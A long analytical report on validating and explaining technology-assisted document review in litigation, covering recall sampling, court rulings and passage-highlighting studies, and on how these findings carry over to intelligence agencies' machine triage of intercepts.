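The estimate is rough because the sample contained only twelve relevant documents. The 95% interval runs from about 7,500 missed documents to 25,300, which puts recall between 70% and 89%. The advertised margin of two percentage points is too wide to help, since two per cent of 2.9 million is 58,000 documents, nearly as many as the lawyers found. They have to calculate the interval from their actual result instead. Even a sample with no relevant documents would be compatible with about 3,600 missed ones.

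The recall estimate is also reliable only if the reader of the sample recognises the relevant documents in it. If the reader overlooks half of the 12, the estimated recall rises to 89% even though the review is no better.

### Software-assisted and manual review in 2011

The best-known evidence for the method is a 2011 comparison by the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack. Courts have cited it repeatedly, including in *Da Silva Moore*, which is listed in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*.

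The data came from TREC, NIST's annual tests of search systems. In 2009, participants searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests. The comparison covers five requests, four handled by a University of Waterloo team and one by H5, a commercial firm. For the manual review, law students or professional reviewers had read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, which can be used to estimate how they would have done on the whole collection. Teams could appeal the reviewers' decisions to a senior lawyer, whose ruling was final.

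| Subject of the request | Recall, software-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, software-assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
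| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Their precision was much higher, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. This suggests that they found at least about as many relevant documents while reading far less.

Precision was only 5.0% because so few documents were relevant. The table and the size of Waterloo's production imply about 2,500 relevant documents on commodity deals, or 0.3% of the collection. At that rate, reviewers who wrongly accept only about 4% of the irrelevant documents get 19 false alarms for every correct find, and so would a classifier with the same error rates.

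Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. They judged that 65% of the rejections were plain errors, 31% came from misreading the definition of relevance, and only 4% were open to argument. One reviewer, looking for evidence of document destruction, had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m.

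The result calls for caution because Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry and the comparison uses two of eleven teams, picked because they seemed most likely to show an advantage. Grossman and Cormack disclose the selection, and the difference in precision still holds after a statistical correction for it. The teams could also consult the senior lawyer who settled the appeals, although the manual reviewers had more detailed written guidance. Grossman and Cormack's article prompted William Webber to re-examine how effective manual review is, as Durusau noted in *How accurate can manual review be?* (2011). Lawyers and vendors then argued over what Webber's reanalysis implied. OrcaTec (2012), a software vendor, disputed a commentator's reading that the reanalysis showed human review to be better.

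In the first phase of its review, the Waterloo team used a screen that showed search terms in context, and spent about 22 seconds on each document. In the second phase, it read plain text in order of score and spent about three seconds on each. This comparison can't show whether highlights helped, because by the second phase the reviewers knew the material and most of the searching was over.

### What judges wanted to know

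*Da Silva Moore* appears to be the first ruling to approve technology-assisted review. The plaintiffs suing MSL had accepted the method in principle but disputed how to apply it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery*, lists that agreement in principle and the large volume of documents among the reasons for approval.

In the ruling, Peck quotes his own article on what he would ask if someone challenged the method. He would want to know what the lawyers had done and why the results were defensible. He might care less about the science inside the "black box" than about whether the method found relevant documents with reasonably high recall and precision. He might let the other side see the training documents and their labels, but the lawyers wouldn't have to explain why they chose each label. MSL went further and agreed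 to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it looked at in training and checking, whether relevant or not.

By 2015 the argument over whether to allow the method had ended in the United States. In *Predictive Coding a.k.a. Computer Assisted Review a.k.a. Technology Assisted Review (TAR)*, which concerned a dispute between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale, Peck called it settled law that a party producing documents may use the method. Judges still disagreed about whether that party must reveal its seed set. Peck thought the other side could protect itself without it by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in what it received, and checking samples of the discarded documents. He also warned against holding software to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review.

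The protocol in that case set out how Rio Tinto's lawyers would validate the software. They would label a control set, a random sample that the software never trains on, and use it to track precision and recall after each round of training. When the figures were good enough, they would sample the documents the software had marked irrelevant. If too many of those labels were wrong, training would start again.

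In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the same judge declined to force the city to use the method at its opponent's request, because the party that holds the documents may choose how to search them. England's High Court approved the method that year in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, where the parties had agreed to it.

*Da Silva Moore* and the *Rio Tinto* ruling both rely on validation of the whole process and do not require a reason for the software's decision on any single document. That suits a court, which has to decide whether a production of thousands of documents is adequate. It helps less when a reviewer is puzzled by a single flag, and it leaves much to the parties. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (2021) points out that, as of January 2021, no recognised body had set standards for these tools or certified any of them.

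### How often the software finds the lawyer's passage

Lawyers want reasons for the software's decisions even when judges don't, and a few studies have tried to supply them. These studies have an advantage over most tests of highlights. Because a document in legal review usually counts as relevant if any part of it is, researchers can ask the reviewing lawyer to mark that part and check whether the software highlights it.

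Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, used 688,294 documents from a concluded legal matter. Lawyers had marked 41,739 of them as relevant and recorded the passage that justified each label. These passages averaged 52 words. The researchers kept the 23,791 documents whose passage had between 10 and 250 words and could be located exactly.

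The researchers cut each document into overlapping snippets of 50, 100 or 200 words and scored every snippet with two linear classifiers. They trained the document model on whole documents, as in ordinary review, and the passage model on the lawyers' passages and random snippets of irrelevant documents. They counted a snippet as correct if it overlapped at all with the lawyer's passage.

| Text shown to the reviewer | Document model correct | Passage model correct |
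|---|---|---|
| Best 50-word snippet | 44% | 48% |
| Best three 50-word snippets | 65% | 71% |
| Best five 50-word snippets | 75% | 79% |
| Best 200-word snippet | 60% | 45% |
| Best five 200-word snippets | 89% | 88% |

In a document of average length, about 970 words, a 50-word snippet chosen at random would overlap the lawyer's passage roughly one time in ten. The software does far better, but its first choice still misses the passage more than half the time. The 89% in the last row isn't worth much, because five 200-word snippets cover at least 600 words, which is most of an average document.

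Chhatwal and colleagues calculate that a lawyer who read only the passage model's best four snippets would skip 720 to 845 words per document, which they extrapolate to a saving equivalent to about 18,000 to 21,000 documents. They did not time anyone, and the calculation covers only relevant documents. In 24% of those, the four snippets do not include the lawyer's passage. The experiments on excerpts showed that people can judge relevance from a single paragraph, but that paragraph has to contain the relevant text.

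Any overlap is a generous test. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, used the same matter and required a snippet to overlap by more than half. (They describe the rule in two ways, as half of the longer text and half of the shorter.) They set the classifier to flag 75% of the relevant documents and compared three ways of choosing a 50-word snippet:

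- The highest score when the classifier reads the snippet alone was correct in 33.5% of documents.
- The largest fall in score when the snippet is removed was correct in 33.2%.
- The largest total weight of the classifier's top 100 keywords was correct in 16.3%.

The first two methods correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, used here to pick a highlight rather than grade one. They were right about equally often, but not on the same documents. The overlap that Mahoney and colleagues report implies that at least one of the two was right in about 42% of documents, but merging their scores found the right passage in only 34.0%. A designer with room for two snippets would do better to show the first method's top two than one from each method, since the top two included the right passage 46.2% of the time.

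These rates may understate how well the software performs, because a document can contain several passages that would justify the same label, and the lawyer marked the one they noticed. Mahoney and colleagues argue that since the software finds the passage in a third of documents, reviewers could decide that third from the snippets alone. The data can't support this conclusion, because the reviewer doesn't know which third it is. Some of the researchers work for Ankura, the consulting firm whose review platform includes the method.

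Scoring passages separately can recover relevant documents that a classifier has rejected, which highlighting documents in the review queue cannot do. In one study, a model trained to find emails about protecting manatees among the public emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, gave a long relevant thread 34.8 out of 100. This was below the cut-off of 50 because the thread had drifted into administrative matters. A snippet from the original email scored 87.0, and the rest of the thread scored 2.9. Scoring passages also produces more false flags on long documents, but the example doesn't show how many.

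Lawyers take longer to mark passages than to label documents. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, tried to avoid the marking on three further legal matters. They used the document model to score 50-word snippets from relevant training documents, then trained a second model on the high-scoring snippets as if lawyers had marked them.

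The study measured how far a document's score fell when the researchers removed all the snippets that a model had selected. It could not measure how often the software found the right passage, because there were no marked passages to check the results against.

| Matter | Fall in score, document model | Words removed | Fall in score, snippet model | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 94 | 0.70 | 190 |
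| B | 0.31 | 67 | 0.31 | 97 |
| C | 0.34 | 113 | 0.52 | 218 |

The snippet model appears to do better on matters A and C, but removing its snippets took out about twice as many words. Mahoney and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the difference. Per word removed, the document model's snippets lowered the score more on all three matters, though the two averages cover somewhat different sets of documents. On matter B, the average score was still about 0.5, the threshold for a flag, after either model's snippets were removed. Much of the evidence on that matter was evidently outside the text that a reviewer would have seen highlighted.

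A passage can affect a model's score without being one a lawyer would choose. In the study of human-rights cases, for example, faithful extracts often failed to satisfy a legal expert. In the document review work, the researchers had marked passages for only one matter and measured score reductions on three others, so nobody can tell whether the snippets that lowered the score were the ones a lawyer would have chosen.

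### Written reasons from a language model

By 2026, some legal review tools used a language model that checks each document against written instructions and returns a verdict, a short reason and supporting quotations. The passage studies all used linear classifiers, so their success rates don't apply to these tools. A language model can quote a complete sentence instead of a window of text that starts mid-sentence, but that sentence may not be what produced the verdict.

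Validation hardly changes, because sampling the discarded documents tests the decisions regardless of the reasons for them. Written instructions now replace the seed set, and lawyers improve them by reading the model's mistakes and rewording. If they measure recall on the same sample they used to revise the instructions, the result will be too high, because they have fitted the instructions to those documents. The Rio Tinto protocol's final sample guards against this if the lawyers draw a new sample after the last revision.

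Written reasons create a new risk when someone checks the discarded documents, because the checker might see a fluent explanation of why each one is irrelevant. Si and colleagues found that people often accept such explanations when they are wrong. If the explanations led the checker in the earlier example to mark 6 of the 12 relevant documents as irrelevant, the estimate of recall would rise from 81% to 89%, and the opposing side would receive a figure inflated by the tool it was meant to test. The checker should label the sample before seeing the model's reasons.

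Reasons may be more useful for finding a mistaken rule than for judging a single document. In the Enron comparison, a professional rejected an email about a stepson's football game, though the senior lawyer considered it relevant to the request on football and gambling. People who reject a document usually leave no note, but a language model might write "concerns children's sport". A lawyer who sees this reason on 200 rejected documents can correct the instruction once. This can work even if the stated reason isn't what led the model to reject them, because the lawyer can run the 200 documents again and see whether the verdicts change.

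### Where intelligence work differs

The validation method depends heavily on relevant items being fairly common. In the legal matter that Chhatwal and colleagues studied, lawyers had labelled 6% of the documents as relevant. In the invented collection of intercepts, about one in 5,000 unflagged messages is relevant. A sample of 2,399 unflagged messages would take 80 hours to read at two minutes each, and would have only a 39% chance of including a relevant one. If it included none, the agency could say with 95% confidence only that it had missed fewer than about 120 relevant messages. If the agency had already found 80 others, its recall could be as low as 40%.

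A legal collection is also fixed. The seven rounds in *Da Silva Moore* were meant to continue until the software's results stabilized, and the final sample came from the same documents the software had sorted. Intercepted messages keep arriving, so there is no final round. When a target buys a new phone or changes a code word, last month's estimate of recall no longer applies to this month's traffic. The agency would have to keep taking new samples, each requiring 80 hours of work.

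Lawsuits and intelligence work also differ in who has a motive to defeat the search. In a lawsuit, it is often the party running the software, which may prefer not to find a damaging email, so judges and opponents have argued a lot about who may see the training documents. The people who wrote the emails usually did so before anyone trained a classifier on them. In intelligence work, the agency wants the search to succeed but the sender may not, and opening the training set to inspection would not stop a sender from writing "spare parts" to mean "centrifuge".

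In litigation, an opposing party who notices a gap in the documents produced can question witnesses and go back to the judge. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore*, for example, had worked at MSL and knew roughly what its files should contain. Nobody who receives an intelligence queue knows what should have been in it, so a missed message may never be discovered. Courts also accept an imperfect search if its cost is in proportion to the case. A production with 80% recall may be adequate when the missing documents resemble the ones already found, but one missed message about an attack can matter more than everything in the queue.

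Findings from legal document review apply better to searching a seized computer than to live interception. A seized computer holds a fixed collection of long documents, mostly written without a classifier in mind, and an agency can sample the documents the classifier rejects, as a law firm does. Finding relevant passages is also more useful in these long documents, because many intercepted messages are shorter than 50 words and a 50-word snippet would highlight the whole message.

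## What intelligence agencies and their analysts report

Nobody outside an intelligence agency can normally check what its search tools have discarded, whereas the other side in a lawsuit can ask to do so. The public record consists mostly of leaked newsletters, articles about prototypes, and interviews with small numbers of analysts. These sources show that agencies have used machine triage since at least 2004 and give some idea of what analysts want from it, but they contain very little about its accuracy.

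### Keyword search in intercepted speech

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence for the United States. Leaked articles from its staff newsletter describe several tools for deciding which recorded calls its linguists should hear first.

NSA's *Technology to Help Transcribers* (2003) describes a planned tool called FORESTPROWL. The office that worked on international crime and drugs planned it when it was losing Spanish transcribers and receiving more calls than the rest could process. Commercial software would index each recording by its phonemes, the units of sound in speech. A second program would search the index using criteria set by expert analysts and score each recording, so that transcribers could start with the most promising. The office had already paid a contractor to test whether the software could find given words, and the results encouraged it to go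 ahead, but the article gives no figures.

Three years later, according to NSA's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), more than 200 analysts had access to some of the agency's tools for searching audio, images and text. One tool, RHINEHART, could check incoming calls against lists of words or search months of past calls. Analysts who searched Persian calls for "negotiations" or "America" found one in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of the new Iraqi government. Another system, VoiceRT, was due to begin operating in Baghdad that September. NSA had designed it to index a million "cuts" (segments of recorded speech) a day.

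By 2011 the NSA had a set of tools called HLT Labs (for "human language technology") that converted speech to text and recognised speakers. *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?* (2011) lists deployments to Afghanistan, Georgia, Texas and Latin America. Keyword search worked best in Spanish. Pashto and Farsi had little training data, and noisy radio recordings seriously degraded the results, although analysts could still find known speakers on unfamiliar frequencies. The morning after his training, a new user in Texas found an unreported call from a drug trafficking target.

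The articles give only two relevant figures, the 200 users and the million cuts a day, and the second is a design target. None gives recall or precision, or compares how long analysts took with and without a tool. The closest they come to such a measurement is a statement by the head of one Latin American site that he had found intelligence about a Cuban official in a fraction of the usual time.

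These are success stories written for colleagues, and a large organisation will have some even if a tool rarely works. Suppose 200 analysts each ran five searches a day for 200 days a year, and only one search in 10,000 turned up something remarkable. (The search figures are invented.) The newsletter would still have 20 successes a year to choose from.

None of the articles describes how the tools displayed a match. A keyword match is the easiest kind of flag to explain, because the analyst chose the word. Marking where the software detected the word shows why the recording was flagged. The detection may be wrong, but the analyst can check it by playing a second or two of audio. A speaker recognition match is harder to explain, because the software compares a voice with a statistical model of a voice, and no single word accounts for the match.

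That may be one reason for the resistance described in NSA's *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011), written by a language analyst who helped introduce the tools in Latin America and Afghanistan. The analyst found it hard to convince veteran linguists that a computer could find a target by voice after the target had changed phone numbers. The analyst credits the tools with helping to find tunnels in Tijuana and bomb threats in Mexico City, but expected the Afghan systems to need many months to perform as well as the Spanish ones. The analyst also concedes that nobody knows how many wrongdoers the agency had overlooked in the data it could not scan. This uncertainty is a good reason to try the tools, but it applies equally to the calls they rank too low for anyone to hear.

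### Colour-coded summaries

*AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), from NSA's technology journal The Next Wave, includes an article on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. NSA researchers, the agency's Laboratory for Analytic Sciences and several outside institutions took part in the work. The article describes research and prototypes but doesn't report any use of them on intercepts.

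One prototype uses highlights to check a summary against its source:

1. A program extracts short assertions from both texts, by identifying names and the relationships between them.
2. A language model converts each assertion into an embedding.
3. The program compares the two sets of embeddings and looks for assertions in the summary that have no close match in the source.
4. The screen colours direct matches green, matches in meaning purple, and assertions with no apparent source yellow.

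Source text that the summary didn't use stays uncoloured, so the analyst can see what was left out, which an ordinary excerpt doesn't show. But the colours only mark where the summary and the source agree, and don't show what caused the model to write a sentence or flag an item.

Statements with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, just as they can have similar strings, so the screen may colour an error as a match. The researchers have a second method, not yet used in the screen, that might catch this. It generates questions from one text, answers them from the other, and checks whether the answers agree.

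Another prototype assigns classifications to government documents, line by line, under official rules. It retrieves the relevant guidance, and the language model writes out its reasoning and cites the guidance. Users can verify that the cited rule supports the classification but, as with the citations that Wallat and colleagues studied, not that the model relied on it. The Next Wave therefore claims too much when it says that users can trace the model's logic this way and verify that it followed policy.

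A third prototype answers questions about a large set of documents. It could find the departure time of a flight to Denver but could struggle to list every product the documents mentioned. It could also fail to connect person A to person C through person B if the evidence reached the model in separate batches. An analyst who relied on it for triage could miss a plot spread across different messages.

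The published tests measured retrieval, using public web pages and 120 queries, such as one on how to tell a dog's age by its teeth. Two language models compared summaries based on different search methods. Each model preferred the summary based on a search by meaning for 56 queries and the one based on a standard keyword search for 22 or 25, depending on the model. Both models tended to favour whichever summary came first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted only consistent preferences. This is evidence that a better search produces better summaries, as judged by language models. The article gives no results from analysts using the coloured screen.

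### What analysts want while sorting

NC State's *How can A.I. Transform Voice Language Analysis?* describes screens that design students and the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences made for three kinds of user. A scanner looks for material that answers an intelligence requirement, a translator turns it into English, and a quality controller checks the translations, summaries and reports. A highlight that suits the scanner may therefore not be enough for the quality controller.

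*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, by Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, gives the most detailed account of what analysts do. They interviewed six experienced analysts in UK defence intelligence by video for about 30 to 45 minutes each, and asked them to describe a memorable task from start to finish. One researcher sorted the answers into themes and drew a diagram of each analyst's reasoning, and the analyst then checked the diagram.

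Four of the six analysts described looking for events that might matter to the people they worked for. One went through reports looking for anything unusual or slightly different, and compared the job to that of a family doctor, who has to recognise when something needs further investigation. This requires knowing what is normal. Most highlights don't show this, because they mark what raised an item's score. Shapley values that compare an item with the average message in the collection come closer to showing it.

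Hepenstal and colleagues found that analysts learn what is normal partly by reading many reports. Tools like FORESTPROWL may interfere with this. NSA presented it as an advantage that junior linguists would process the most promising calls instead of going through the rest. They would produce more, but they might also take longer to learn what an ordinary call sounds like, and so be worse at noticing when the tool had flagged one. Giving them a random sample of unflagged calls would help them learn this, and would also help in estimating the tool's recall.

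Linguists also need more than the words. An analyst writing about HLT Labs for NSA lists the speaker's tone, accent and mood, the type of device, the pattern of contacts and the nearest cell tower as clues to intent. A transcript with highlighted words omits all of these.

Analysts also have to work out how much to trust the tool. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), draws on conversations with intelligence experts and observation of them at work. It describes analysts comparing a system's answer with answers from other sources, which helps them learn about the system as well as the world. The guide argues that analysts decide faster when they can see how the system reached its answer, but it gives no timings.

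### What they want when they have to defend a judgment

Other people will question an analyst's conclusions. Four of the six analysts in Hepenstal and colleagues' study kept records that traced their judgments and caveats back to the source reports. One wanted to be able to answer questions about a conclusion "a month later, or 3 years later". Before sending out a conclusion, analysts also asked colleagues to argue against it.

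A quotation with a link to the original message fits both this need and the sourcing rules in Directive 203. A record of why the machine flagged the message is harder to keep. After three years the agency will probably have retrained or replaced the classifier, and running the new one on the old message would produce a new explanation. To reconstruct the original reason, the agency would have to save the score, the highlight and the model version along with the message.

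Hepenstal and colleagues conclude that systems should explain their results, since analysts can't apply their expertise to an unexplained answer or learn from it. This inference is reasonable, but the researchers made it, not the analysts, who were describing their own work. The study didn't test any of the systems the researchers suggest.

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied the officials who receive finished analysis. They work at or with the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), and GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials between June 2023 and January 2024. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed made-up output from a plausible classifier in a scenario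 about election security.

The senior officials wanted strong assurance that the system performed well. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to establish causes, and they were readier to believe its output when a non-AI source supported it. Their knowledge of the technology varied widely, so Hughes and colleagues recommend that every report be readable without technical knowledge, with details about the system's performance and limits available on request. Analysts would remain responsible for evaluating the system's accuracy and error rates.

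A highlight can't provide an error rate. It also isn't the independent support these officials wanted, because it comes from the same system as the flag. To corroborate the flag, an analyst has to find another source, such as a customs record.

A report from CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, offers a way to describe what else is missing. It treats an explanation as agreement between two parties about which features matter and why, and distinguishes three levels of relevance. In the invented centrifuge message, they might be:

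| Level | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Features that typically occur together | "Centrifuge", "shipment" and a watch-listed sender |
| Belief | A reason why they occur together | The sender buys parts for a weapons programme |
| Policy | A justification that leads to action | Messages about such purchases should go to the procurement team |

A highlight provides only one of the three levels, the cluster. An experienced analyst can often fill in the other two in seconds, but a newcomer may not be able to, and an official who has to approve an operation needs all three. CREST also recommends that explanations suit their audience and let the recipient take part, and a static pattern of colours does neither. The levels are a way to think about explanations and don't show which explanations improve decisions.

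### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts disagree about whether the tools save work. NSA told its staff that language technology saved linguists "countless hours". NC State says speech recognition added tasks to analysts' work. Dstl believes that AI can cut the time needed for some decisions from days or weeks to minutes, but that analysts then lose part of the time saved working out why the system gave its answer. Some analysts felt as though they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

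These claims are compatible if analysts using the tools spend less time searching but more time checking. Hughes and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. A useful estimate would also subtract the time analysts spend correcting the transcripts.

A more serious conflict concerns trust. Dstl warns that untrusted systems worth millions of pounds end up abandoned in cupboards. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked about real incidents in which people had gained or lost trust in an AI tool used for intelligence. The factors mentioned most often were the tool's performance and how well it could be explained, and most incidents involved at least two factors. Trust also depended on the people who built the tool or used its results, and on whether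 its users had helped to develop it.

This helps to explain why analysts adopt a tool, but adoption is a poor measure of success. The experiments on reliance showed that explanations can lead people to accept more wrong answers, and an analyst persuaded this way would probably report trusting the tool more. Hughes and colleagues warn that analysts who consider a system infallible may stop challenging it, and that a tool tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material. Dorton and Harper's incidents show what changed people's trust, but the changes may not have been justified.

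It is also unclear how technical an explanation should be. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* summarises an earlier CETaS report from 2022, based on consultations with stakeholders. That report found that technical explanations of machine learning tended to focus on mathematics, while analysts would use the output in ways highly specific to their work, and it stressed the importance of their expertise. A list of attributions might therefore suit an engineer auditing a classifier but be useless to a linguist with a long queue of material to review.

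The two UK sources from 2023 and 2024 also differ about human judgment. Hughes and colleagues emphasise cognitive biases that AI could make worse. For example, an early AI-based report of an imminent attack might keep influencing officials after human analysts had concluded the risk was lower. A designer who shared this concern might hide the highlights until the analyst had formed a first opinion, but the highlights would then save much less time.

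Dstl thinks people have made too much of bias. It argues that the best-known experiments used questions with right answers, which intelligence problems often lack, and that constant warnings about bias can replace an analyst's healthy scepticism with self-doubt. But Dstl also distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that can be checked, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. Deciding whether a message is about a weapons shipment is much closer to a puzzle, because a second analyst with more time can usually check the decision. Controlled experiments should therefore be more informative about triage than about forecasting.

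Both CETaS and the US directive on analytic standards call for analysts to express uncertainty in standard terms. It is still unclear whether uncertainty figures from a language model would help them do so. According to a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, it is also unclear how analysts use such figures or how the figures affect analysts' trust and reliance. The report proposes research on these questions.

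### Why interviews can't settle the question

An analyst can say accurately which screen is easier to use, but can't know how many relevant messages they missed while using it. Dstl accepts that users may misjudge their own performance, but still considers it worth asking them about their experience. Their feedback is useful because they can report problems they notice, such as a highlight that covers the wrong part of a conversation or takes too long to load.

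The samples are also too small to show how common a preference is. Four of the six analysts Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed mentioned an audit trail. Even if the six had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all analysts who would mention one would run from 22% to 96%. The other two may also keep audit trails but not have mentioned them, since the interviews were about particular tasks. Interviews like these are much better for discovering needs than for ranking them.

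The UK studies are not fully independent of one another. Hepenstal works at Dstl, which wrote the guide, and the two CETaS reports share authors. People in a small field tend to share assumptions, including the assumption that greater transparency helps. The 2024 CETaS study also excluded attacks on AI systems and the use of AI in operational decisions, so it offers little evidence about senders who try to mislead a triage tool.

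An agency is unlikely to publish the most useful evidence, which would be cases where a misleading highlight caused an analyst to discard an important message, because it would reveal what the agency collects and how someone could avoid detection. Even the leaked newsletters mostly describe successes. The absence of known failures is therefore not evidence that the tools are safe.

Dstl says measurements are lacking because few military analysts are free to take part in controlled tests, permission takes a long time, and the results may not reach statistical significance. But SUMMAC recruited 51 professional analysts in the 1990s, and a smaller group can produce useful data if each person judges many items. Suppose 12 analysts each judged 200 old messages, half of them relevant, with highlights on a random half of the messages. At two minutes a message, each analyst would need about seven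 hours. If highlights raised the share of relevant messages missed from 10% to 15%, and the judgments were independent, the test would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the increase. An agency may already have run a test like this and kept the result secret.
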